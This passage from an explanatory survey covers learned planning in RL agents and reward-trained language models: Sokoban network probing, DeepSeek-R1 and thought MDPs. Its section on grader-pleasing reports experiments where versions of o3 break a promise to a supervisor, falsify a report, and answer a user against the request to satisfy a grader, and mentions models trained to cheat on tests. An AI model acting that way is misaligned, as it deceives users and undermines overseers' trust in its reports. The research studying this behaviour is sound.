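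Probing also gave evidence against the idea that the network stores its plan as a list of actions, one for each future step. Probes predicted the next ten actions only slightly better from the network's activity than from the picture of the board, even though they received the activity for the whole board. The plan apparently consists of routes, without specifying when the network will take each step.

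In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own network of this design and used a probe to predict box movements up to 50 steps in advance with over 90 per cent accuracy.

### Plans that improve before the first move

Bush and colleagues made their agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. They read the plan after each tick and found that the arrows matched the agent's later behaviour more and more closely.

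In one level, the network's first plan was to push a box down a corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box and target. Within a few ticks, a longer route had replaced it. In other levels, the plan at first assigned two boxes to the same target and later reassigned one of them. These examples suggest that the network checks its plans, but they don't show how often it does so, because the researchers made the levels by hand to show the plans clearly.

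A set of levels with a corridor gives more systematic evidence. Each level had a box beside a target at the corridor's entrance and another box and target at the far end, as in the example above. The agent had to move the first box out of the way, although pushing it onto the target would have earned an immediate reward. Bush and colleagues varied the corridor's length and counted how many steps the agent had to wait to solve at least half of the levels. It needed none when the corridor was 2 squares long, one at 6 squares, two at 10 and three at 14.

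This is the pattern to expect if the network extends a planned path backward from the far end of the corridor, a few squares at a time. Until the path reaches the entrance, nothing in the plan conflicts with pushing the first box onto the target. There is no obvious reason why a rule of thumb such as "don't block corridors" would take more time to apply to longer corridors.

### Making the agent take the long way round

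To test whether the plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In 200 of them, the agent had to walk to the part of the board with the boxes and targets. In another 200, it had to push a box to a target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route.

The researchers then edited the network's activity while it played. To make an answer more likely, they added the probe's weights for that answer to the activity. They added the weights for "never" at every square on the short route and, at the start of the long route, the weights for the direction that led along it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random probe weights.

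| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Random edits sometimes worked too, though their success varied greatly from one random probe to another. So disturbing the activity along the short route can sometimes be enough to send the agent the other way. This makes the result for box routes in the first layer fairly weak. The third-layer results are much harder to explain this way, especially for boxes.

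Another experiment used edits to improve the agent's play. The agent solved none of 200 more levels with corridors unless it had time to wait. Adding an arrow that led into the corridor, or one that moved the first box aside, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed, although this depended on the layer and the strength of the edit. A crude disturbance is much less likely to help an agent solve a puzzle than to make it take a worse route.

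All these levels were handmade and fairly simple. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their own network on standard hard levels, where a wrong push often makes the level unsolvable. Editing the plan for a box changed its movement as intended in 49 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 83 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously stranding the box. Some edits seem to have failed because the network avoided pushes that led to a dead end. When the researchers steered the network towards a poor plan and then stopped editing, it usually formed a better plan and followed it.

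The plan for the agent's own steps had much less influence in these levels, at 7 and 21 per cent on the same two measures. The routes for the boxes seem to be the main plan, and the agent's steps mostly follow from them.

### Walking in circles to gain time

If waiting helps an agent finish levels, training on reward should lead it to wait. The agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024 had no action for standing still, but it sometimes walked in a small circle back to where it started without touching a box. In their version of the game, each step reduced the reward by 0.1, so six steps of pacing reduced it by 0.6. Finishing a level added 10. Those six steps therefore increase the expected reward if they raise the chance of finishing by 6 percentage points, or even less, since an agent in a level it can no longer solve keeps losing 0.1 a step until time runs out.

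The researchers recorded 13,702 of these circles in medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps. Several results suggest that the circles give the network time to compute. The plan was worse than usual when a circle began, and it improved faster during circles than at comparable times in other levels. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps first, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they made it stand still for as many steps as a circle had taken, it then followed the same path as before for at least the next 30 steps in 60 per cent or more of the levels. They also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and these often stood still where the original would have circled.

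Jensen and colleagues gave their network an action for thinking, but the Sokoban agent had to find ordinary moves that could serve the same purpose.

### How a path grows

Probes show that the network holds a plan, but not how it makes one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the network's planning method by reading its weights.

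Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, which are grids with one number per square. The team inspected all 96 channels by eye and found that 59, which they called path channels, carried the plan. In a path channel for pushing boxes right, high activity at a square means that a box there will go right. Other path channels cover other directions, the agent's own steps, or combinations of these. The remaining 37 channels mark things like the positions of targets and the very next move, or have no clear meaning.

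To test this division, the researchers erased the information a set of channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute whatever it could from the current board. Erasing this information from the path channels cut the number of medium-difficulty levels the network solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing it from the other 37 channels cut the number by 10.5 per cent. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also tried erasing it from a random 37 of them, which still cut the number by 41.3 per cent. The plan the network uses is therefore mostly in the path channels, though the others evidently contribute something.

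A path begins where the network detects a box, a target or the agent, and kernels extend it from there. A kernel is a small block of weights, here three squares by three, that computes a square's new activity from the activity of that square and its neighbours. In the channels for pushing right, one kernel passes activity one square to the right, extending a path forward from a box. Another passes activity one square to the left, extending a path backward from a target, because a box pushed right onto a square must come from the square to its left. When the two paths meet, they form a complete route. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and Bush and colleagues had already suspected it from the way the arrows appeared.

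Other kernels start a turn by passing activity from the channel for one direction to the channel for another. Their weights are smaller, so a path tends to run straight until it can't go any further. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which stops the path.

More than one route is often possible. The channels for different directions suppress one another at each square, so a slightly more active direction soon shuts off the rest. In a level with two equally good routes to a target, both appeared at first and one disappeared within a couple of steps. Removing the connections through which the two directions suppressed each other kept both routes active.

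Suppression could also erase plans that the network will need later. For example, two boxes may have to pass through the same square at different times in different directions. The network handles this by keeping moves more than about ten steps away in separate long-term channels, outside the competition. Once the first box has gone through, the second box's move passes into the short-term channels.

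### One blocked path and its replacement

The researchers traced a wrong turn in a 20-by-20 level. A path growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could continue upward or turn left. Straight paths have the advantage, so the upward branch won and the left branch faded. The upward branch then met a wall, turned a corner and ran into a second wall.

At the second wall, the activity became strongly negative. The kernels that extend paths also pass on negative activity, so it spread back along the path and weakened the upward branch at the junction. With less to suppress it, the left branch recovered and grew until it met the path coming from the box.

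The competition between branches can be reversed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the upward branch starts at 0.9 and the left branch at 0.4, and each is reduced by half of the other's strength. The upward branch keeps 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, while the left branch falls to 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05 and stops growing. If the dead end later takes 1 away from the upward branch's 0.9, that branch falls to −0.1 and no longer suppresses the left branch, which returns to 0.4.

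When the researchers made the activity at the wall positive, the path never retreated, and the plan ran through the wall. They made the same change in cases from 512 levels where a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activity. The plan then kept its strength 85 per cent of the time in the long-term channels, but only 49 per cent of the time in the short-term channels. This is probably because negative activity has other uses in the short-term channels, including the competition between directions.

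Bush and colleagues had seen similar replacements when they changed a level during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network found a new route over the next few steps. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network sometimes took it and sometimes kept to the longer route. They suspect that the network treats some routes as finished. Competition between paths might cause this, because an already strong route would suppress a new one before it could grow.

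### Does the network evaluate its plans?

There is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. Whether it evaluates them depends on what counts as evaluation. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) defined search as generating several plans, evaluating the predicted outcome of each and choosing the one with the highest value. They looked for a value attached to each plan and didn't find one, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense.

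According to the later work on kernels, activity in the path channels acts partly like a value, since targets strengthen a path, obstacles weaken it and the network takes the strongest path. But this activity doesn't measure how much reward a path would bring. Each step reduces the reward, so a short route earns more than a long one. The network usually takes the short route because paths grow a few squares at a time and a short path is usually completed first.

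Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by giving the network two partly completed routes to a target, one of 13 squares and one of 7. The network chose the longer route when both were two squares short of the target, but chose the shorter one when the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two. A planner that compared total lengths would have chosen the shorter route both times.

So the network predicts consequences, in that it computes whether a route is open and whether two routes conflict, but it chooses the route that connects first. In ordinary levels this gives nearly the same choices as maximising reward, and nothing in training corrected the difference.

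The researchers regard the network as a mesa-optimiser, a term from AI safety for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Safety researchers worry that such a system's goal may differ from the one its designers rewarded. Here the difference is small and harmless, and finding it took a detailed reading of the weights.

### Part of a model inside a model-free agent

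The kernels that extend paths encode part of a world model. The one that passes activity to the right encodes the fact that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right, and the negative activity at walls encodes the fact that a box can't enter them. "Model-free" still describes how the network learned, because nobody supplied a model and no part of the training rewarded accurate predictions of the next board. But the term would be misleading as a description of what the trained network computes.

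Reward prediction errors therefore trained a procedure for finding routes, not just a set of stored values. With the network's weights fixed, the procedure works on boards the network has never seen. The network that Wang and colleagues trained by meta-reinforcement learning also seemed to plan, but on a map that never changed. The Sokoban network has learned rules that hold on every board, and it takes the positions of the walls, boxes and targets from its input.

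Four other networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, learned the same method, with path channels, extending kernels and competition between directions. In the network the researchers studied most closely, the competition had developed by about 19 million of its 2 billion training steps.

The design made this method unusually easy to learn. The network's activity is laid out like the board, and its kernels apply the same rule to every square, as the game does. The kernels also pass activity between neighbouring squares, which matches how boxes move. Guez and colleagues found that an ordinary recurrent network without the grid layout solved 74 per cent of the levels, compared with 99 per cent for the network with it. They also found that a simple network without the grid layout gained nothing from extra time. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning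 in a non-recurrent image network that plays Sokoban and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains unknown whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment.

The method also has trouble with long paths. All the training boards were small, and activity fades as a path gets longer. On zigzag boards, the network solved every size up to 15 squares by 15 and failed at 16 or more, however long it waited. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 let it solve boards up to 25 by 25. Some of its behaviour remains unexplained, such as how it decides when to switch from one box to another.

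The goal never changes either. If the targets are somewhere new, the network plans routes to them immediately, because their positions are in its input. It even planned routes on boards where the experimenters had left out the agent, so nothing could push the boxes. But it has no input for setting a different goal, such as lining the boxes up against a wall, or for indicating that one of the targets has become worthless. It shares with people the abilities to look ahead and revise a plan. Moving the first box away from the corridor also resembles a subgoal, since that move earns no reward in itself. These experiments did not test whether the network's plans would change if the value of an outcome changed, as Adams and Dickinson did with their rats.

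### Look-ahead that a network learned from search

Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that the network in Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, represents good moves a few turns ahead, and that these representations affect which move it chooses now. Chess is a much harder game than Sokoban, and the design of Leela's network is unrelated to growing paths across a grid.

But Leela's network learned from a search procedure that plans. During training, this procedure uses the rules of chess to look ahead from each position, and the network learns to match its results. The network's own look-ahead is therefore evidence that a network can absorb planning from a planner, but much weaker evidence that reward alone can produce planning.

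Other researchers later found that Leela's network sometimes reaches the solution to a chess puzzle in its middle layers, but a learned preference for safe moves overrides it in the last layers. A network can therefore look ahead correctly and still choose its move through something closer to habit.

### Foraging without a map

A more natural setting would test whether planning can emerge with less help from the design. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to survive in a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. An agent could see only a 9-by-11 window of it. The agents had to find cows to eat and water to drink, sleep when tired and avoid predators. Their reward depended on keeping health, food, drink and energy above half of the maximum. The landscape was new every time. The main network was recurrent and learned by a model-free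 method, and its activity had no grid layout.

The trained agents first explored in widening loops, then later went straight back to places where they had found food. They tended to choose places they had visited recently, where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators. Agents without recurrence did much worse, so memory mattered.

The researchers also used the network's activity to predict where the agent would be, and did better than chance for 50 to 100 steps ahead. They conclude that model-free agents can develop planning-like behaviour without an explicit world model.

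This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from Sokoban. The agents were trained from reward and also trained to predict their own position. When the researchers left out the position training, they could no longer estimate the agents' positions better than chance, so reward alone had not taught the network to represent the agent's position or destination. The agents also did worse in large landscapes.

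Even with the extra training, an estimate of a future position needn't come from a plan. An agent that has begun to walk north will probably be further north in 50 steps, whether or not it has a destination. The return to good feeding places shows that the agents remember them and choose sensibly among them, but they could do this using learned values for those places. The researchers didn't edit the network's activity as Bush and colleagues did. If changing the network's apparent destination sent the agent to a different patch of food, the case that it plans its journeys would be much stronger.

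## Language models trained by reward to reason before answering

The Sokoban network began with random weights, so everything it could do came from playing one game for reward. Before a language model gets any reward training, its developers train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of words of text, including many examples of people solving problems. Some developers then use reward to train the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Readers can see at least part of the resulting planning, but it is harder to tell how much of it the reward produced.

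### Eight answers to one question

The Chinese company DeepSeek described this kind of training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only from predicting text, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. They told the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer. The model earned reward for a correct answer and for keeping to the format. The content and length of the reasoning did not affect the reward. They called the trained model R1-Zero.

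For each question, the model wrote 16 separate answers. The training method then compared each answer's reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group differ. Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

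Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The same calculation for other groups shows where the model learns most:

| Right answers out of 8 | Average reward | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
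|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a strong push. A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, teaches it nothing.

The average is the only prediction of reward in this method. It estimates how well the model currently does on the question, so the reward minus the average is a simple reward prediction error. But the training program calculates a new average for each group and then discards it. It has no critic and stores no value for a half-finished solution, so value can't spread backwards step by step as it did from the food tray to the lever. All the tokens in an answer get the same credit, so a pointless remark in a right answer gains as much as the step that solved the problem. The useful step gains more only over many answers, because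 it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

DeepSeek's researchers left out the value function partly because it would have to predict from a partial answer whether the final answer will be right. This is very hard, since a model that revises its reasoning may later contradict what it wrote first. The usual alternative, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to make these predictions. In a comparison on mathematics problems with a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than DeepSeek's method with one parameter at a common setting, 0.95, and almost as well when the researchers raised it to 1. At 1, PPO compares each prediction with the final reward and no longer uses later predictions as a substitute for it. In this comparison, then, that substitution, which makes temporal-difference learning efficient, seems to have hurt performance.

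### Checking and backtracking in writing

R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its answers also grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens. At step 8,200 of 10,400, the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the answer length jumped.

The model increasingly checked its results, reflected on its method and tried alternatives. Partway through training, for example, it was solving an equation with one square root inside another. It squared both sides twice, reached an equation in the fourth power of x, then stopped, wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to the original equation. Its use of "wait" in such reflections rose suddenly during training.

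*Critique-GRPO* (2025) names several of these habits. Setting subgoals means dividing a problem into smaller steps. Verification means checking an intermediate result, and backtracking means recognising that an approach has failed and trying another. In backward chaining, the model reasons from the desired result to what would produce it, which is how O'Reilly and colleagues think people mostly plan. Backtracking revises a plan in words, roughly as the Sokoban network revised its plan when a blocked path faded and another grew in its place.

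These habits can also appear when training uses a value function, as PPO does. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) describes training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO and without any worked examples of reasoning. It gives examples in which the model checked its steps, corrected itself and backtracked.

R1-Zero is better evidence of what reward can do than DeepSeek-R1, the company's later, more polished model. Before training R1 by reward, the researchers fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of reasoning that they had chosen and edited to include reflection and verification in the first person. They say that R1's vivid style of thinking mainly reflects their own engineering. But they acknowledge that R1-Zero's base model was also trained on many examples of reasoning, because its training text contained a lot of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in that text contained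 answers written by OpenAI's models.

### Why would reward favour thinking?

Writing "let me check that" earns no reward and changes nothing outside the model. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, ask when model-free learning would still favour such steps. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, which specifies the possible situations, the actions, the chances of moving from one situation to another, and the rewards. They add thought states and thought actions. A thought action changes only the agent's thought state and earns no reward, but it takes a time step, so any later reward counts for less.

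An agent's policy can depend on its thought state, so one policy can contain several sub-policies. In Hanna and Corrado's example, an agent stands in a row of squares with a goal at the right-hand end. It starts in one thought state, where it always walks left, and a single thought action can switch it to the other, where it always walks right.

Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and the agent is three steps away. If it were already in the better thought state, it would reach the goal on its third step, so its position would be worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Thinking takes one extra step to switch to that state, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Acting on the current sub-policy is worth 0 because it leads away from the goal. Even a single step to the right is worth 0 at this stage, because the agent would then go left again.

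Hanna and Corrado analyse an idealised kind of learning called policy iteration. In each round, the agent works out what every option is worth if it follows its current policy afterwards, and then switches to the best option everywhere. Three steps from the goal, the options compare like this:

| Round | Step right | Think first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.729 | Think |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.729 | Either |
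| 3 | 0.81 | 0.729 | Step right |

In the first round, the agent learns to step directly to the goal from the square beside it. In each later round, it learns the direct route from one square farther away. By the third round, it can walk straight to the goal from three steps away. Doing so is worth 0.81, and the agent stops thinking at that square.

The example illustrates two general results. The first, a proposition, is that an optimal policy in a thought MDP never thinks. If it did, the agent could do better by immediately taking the action it would take after thinking, because that would avoid the delay. The second, a theorem, is that a round of policy iteration on the way to that policy can replace an action with a thought only if the agent's existing policy already earns more reward from the new thought state than from the old one. So reward can teach an agent to think only if thinking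 gives it access to something useful that it can already do.

A related result applies more directly to learning by trial and error. Suppose an agent reaches the goal 1 per cent of the time in its usual thought state and 50 per cent of the time in another, and it happens to switch to the other on 10 per cent of attempts. It then succeeds by switching on 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 per cent of attempts, compared with 1 per cent if it never switched, so it has more successes to learn from. If it switched on only 1 in 1,000 attempts, the better thought state would hardly help.

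The proposition doesn't imply that language models will eventually stop reasoning. Its proof assumes that delay reduces the agent's reward, whereas R1-Zero earned the same reward for a right answer however long it took, within the limit. The proof also assumes that the agent can learn the right action for each situation separately, but a language model is given problems it has never seen and may be unable to work out the answer before it writes the first token. R1-Zero's answers grew longer with training.

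### An agent that tells itself where to go

Hanna and Corrado also tested whether language models meet the theorem's condition. They asked 11 models to add five four-digit numbers. When the models had to answer immediately, none got more than 7.2 per cent right. When the researchers first wrote out the running totals, accuracy rose in every model, to between 28.5 and 96.1 per cent. This shows that the models do much better from some thought states. But the researchers had supplied correct running totals, so the models had only one addition left to do. The test doesn't show how often a model would produce those totals itself.

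A second experiment followed the whole process in a simple agent without language. The agent moved around a five-by-five grid and could also output the letters A, B or C, which had no effect on the grid. The researchers first trained it to imitate a wanderer that picked a letter at random and walked to the corresponding corner, the bottom right for A and the top left for B. The wanderer often switched letters. After this training, the agent also wandered between the two corners. The researchers then rewarded it for a new task, going to the bottom right and then to the top left.

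The agent quickly learned to output A, walk to the bottom right, output B and walk to the top left. Agents that started from random weights never learned the task, whether or not they could output letters. A pretrained agent that couldn't output letters did learn it, but much more slowly. It had found another way to prompt itself. After moving down two or three times in a row, it tended to keep going to the bottom right. The Sokoban agent that walked in circles to gain time had also used ordinary moves for a purpose that its designers hadn't provided for.

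The letters come close to being explicit goals. Each one stands for an outcome, the agent produces it before acting, and the agent's later steps depend on it. The agent learned from reward which letter to choose and when. But it had already learned by imitation to link each letter to a corner, and learning from reward depended on that link.

### Habits a model had before the reward

If Hanna and Corrado are right, two language models given the same reward training should improve by different amounts, depending on what they could already do. Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found such a difference between two small models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and Qwen improved far more. Before any reward training,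 Qwen already tended to check its work, backtrack, set subgoals and reason backwards, while Llama mostly didn't.

The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't show that these habits made the difference. Gandhi and colleagues therefore took models that lacked the habits and fine-tuned them on a small number of examples of those habits. Reward training then worked much better. This is good evidence that the habits help cause the improvement, at least on Countdown, where checking and backtracking mattered most. The researchers expect other habits to matter in tasks such as programming or creative writing.

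### Does reward add anything new?

Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model's reasoning after reward training stays within the limits of its base model, the version that has learned only from text. They counted a problem as solved if any of a model's tries was right. The reward-trained models solved more problems than their base models with one try per problem, but fewer with a large number of tries.

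Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems on any one try. After reward training, it has a 90 per cent chance on each of six problems and no chance on the other four.

| Tries per problem | Base model solves | Reward-trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful when someone wants a single answer, but it has concentrated on approaches that worked and lost some that occasionally worked on other problems. DeepSeek's method could have this effect because it can strengthen only answers the model has produced. If the model has a 5 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, 44 per cent of groups of 16 answers contain no correct one, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

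Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add new patterns of reasoning.

How much this limits reward training depends on what counts as new. A base model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. A proof that it would write once in a billion tries is within its range in principle, but nobody would ever see it. A high score over many tries may also include lucky guesses, especially when the answer is just a number. Hanna and Corrado's agent would also pass this test before reward training, because it must sometimes have wandered to the bottom right and then to the top left by chance. Reward training made it do this reliably and on purpose, at least in the sense that it output the right letters first.

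Training can also move the limit in stages. Suppose a solution needs two habits, each of which a model shows on 1 per cent of tries. It will show both on only 1 try in 10,000, too rarely for reward to strengthen the combination. If training on easier problems first raises one habit to 90 per cent, both will appear on about 1 try in 110, and reward can begin to have an effect. Training that moves from easier to harder problems is called a curriculum, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can take models beyond the abilities of their base model. Developers have also greatly expanded reward training since Yue and colleagues tested models in early 2025, so their result may not hold for later models.

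The two sides agree that pretraining supplies the material for reasoning. By predicting text, a model learns what follows from what and sees examples of how people check and revise their reasoning. Reward then selects among the lines of reasoning the model produces. Prediction and reward have much the same roles in Byrnes's account.

### Models that aim to please the grader

A model that backtracks must have some aim, if only a correct answer. Reward training may also give it another aim, the reward itself. But as Turner argued, an agent can learn from reward without coming to pursue it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its work, and its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior.

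A model's ordinary output rarely shows whether it is trying to satisfy the user or the grader, because when the grader rewards what the user wants, both aims lead to the same program. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy adopted the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

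The researchers put the grader and the users in conflict because, in early experiments that changed only one party's supposed preference, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model could then adopt the grader's style to please the user.

The team applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different stages of a single run of reward training that included no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The models' preferences between those other parties changed comparatively little during training. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

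Another experiment used a choice with more at stake. To start a programming task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

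| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The same was true in a second test, where the model could succeed by falsifying a report.

This experiment resembles the tests psychologists use on rats. The new information came from documents, away from the task, and the test gave no reward. A stored habit of keeping or breaking promises would have been the same in both copies, so the difference between them suggests that the late version represented the grader's approval as an outcome and chose its actions according to what it believed would bring it about. Dickinson and Balleine's first criterion requires this kind of knowledge. The experiment didn't test their second criterion,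 since nobody made approval worthless to see whether the model would stop seeking it.

It also doesn't show that approval is the model's ultimate goal rather than a subgoal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks approval for its own sake or as a way to get something else, such as avoiding changes to itself.

Some of these models could state the aim. When a user asked one model for a random odd number, a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, the early and late versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of their reasoning, and acted to satisfy them in 39 to 42 per cent of cases. But written reasoning is an unreliable guide, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it.

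The method has been checked on models whose loyalties the researchers knew because they had trained them in.

To do this, they trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. Two models that another group had trained to cheat on programming tests also favoured the grader more than the original models did. On one measure, the gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The main result still comes from one training run, and fine-tuning on documents may change a model in unintended ways.

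Reward training could produce this aim because working out what the grader rewards helps in nearly all programming tasks, while a habit such as always testing edge cases helps in only some. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a simple mathematical model, accordingly proposes that reward-seeking becomes more likely as the training tasks become more varied. In that model, enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it was very rare at the start. It still has to be present at the start, and a language model has already learned about tests and graders from text before reward training begins.

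### Better moves that models represent but don't make

A language model can represent the information it needs without acting on it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three language models navigate a five-by-five grid with hidden obstacles. At each step, a model saw only the neighbouring squares, but its instructions included a record of everything it had seen so far. The models often went back and forth between the same squares even when that record showed a better route.

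The researchers used linear probes, like those in the Sokoban studies, to test whether the models' activity contained the value of each possible move. They defined this value by the length of the shortest remaining route, treating unseen squares as open. The probes usually identified the best move, even where an obstacle required a detour from the direct path to the goal.

The first two columns of numbers in the table are shares of all positions tested. The last two are the shares of 100 new maps that each model solved before and after the researchers edited its activity.

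| Model | Chose a worse move, probe found the best | Chose a worse move, probe missed the best | Solved before editing | Solved after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 0.3% | 14% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.2% | 58% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 1.6% | 59% | 68% |

When a model chose a bad move, the probe still identified the best one more than 95 per cent of the time. In a simulated online shop, the researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product from 40 sampled continuations. In about 40 to 44 per cent of cases, the models chose the worse product while the probe identified the better one.

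A probe can find information that the model never uses, and the first edits suggested that this was partly true here, because changing the activity in the direction that the probe read had little consistent effect on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues then compared positions that differed only in whether one square was blocked, and measured how the activity changed as the values of the moves changed. Adding this change in the later layers shifted the models towards the better move, while random changes of the same size had no consistent effect. Some of the improvement on the maps may instead have come from the researchers' program, which also replaced moves into known obstacles with the legal move that the probe rated highest.

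In actor-critic terms, these models contained something like a critic's estimate, but the actor didn't reliably follow it. The models chose moves with little or no written reasoning, and the researchers read their activity before they had produced any tokens. If reasoning works as Hanna and Corrado propose, by moving a model into a state from which it acts better, it might help these models use the values they already represent. Researchers could test this by letting the models reason at length and counting how often they still chose a worse move than the one the probe had found.

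## Agents that can be given any goal, and the world model they must contain

A user can ask a language model for almost anything, but the Sokoban network can only push boxes onto targets. The simplest way to make a value function work for more than one goal is to make the goal one of its inputs. The agent then learns V(s,g), the value of a situation s when the goal is g, instead of V(s), the value of s for one fixed goal.

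### One row of values for each goal

Imagine a grid with two rows of three squares and a wall between the rows that leaves a gap only at the right-hand end. Someone walking through it would pass A, B and C along the top, then come back along the bottom through D, E and F. F is therefore directly below A but five steps away. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 1 and ends the trip, and that γ is 0.9. An agent that always takes the shortest route then has these values:

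| Goal | At A | At B | At C | At D | At E | At F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.9 | 1 | – | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| E | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | – | 1 |
| F | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | – |

An ordinary value function has only one of these rows. An agent that has learned only the row for C will go to C whatever goal it is given. An agent that has learned all the rows can change direction as soon as its goal changes. At D, for example, it turns back if the goal is C and carries on if the goal is F.

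Six goals need 30 numbers, but a grid of 100 by 100 squares would need almost 100 million. In 1993, Leslie Kaelbling was already working on agents that learn to reach any goal. In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues proposed a single network that takes both the situation and the goal as input and returns the value. Such a network can estimate values for combinations that were not in its training data, because for every goal, the value falls by a tenth with each extra step away.

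The rule for training it is the usual one with g added:

error = r + γV(next,g) − V(now,g)

Here r is 1 if the step reaches g and 0 otherwise. One step can train the values for every goal, because the program records which square the agent has reached. A step from D to E reaches goal E, moves closer to F and moves away from C. Programs usually learn a separate value for each action, so that a step in the wrong direction doesn't lower the value of a good position.

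### Turning failed attempts into successes

Distant goals are hard to learn because an untrained agent almost never reaches them. Suppose an agent starts at A with the goal of reaching F, but gets only to D before time runs out. It receives no reward, so it learns nothing, like the cached learner in the empty maze.

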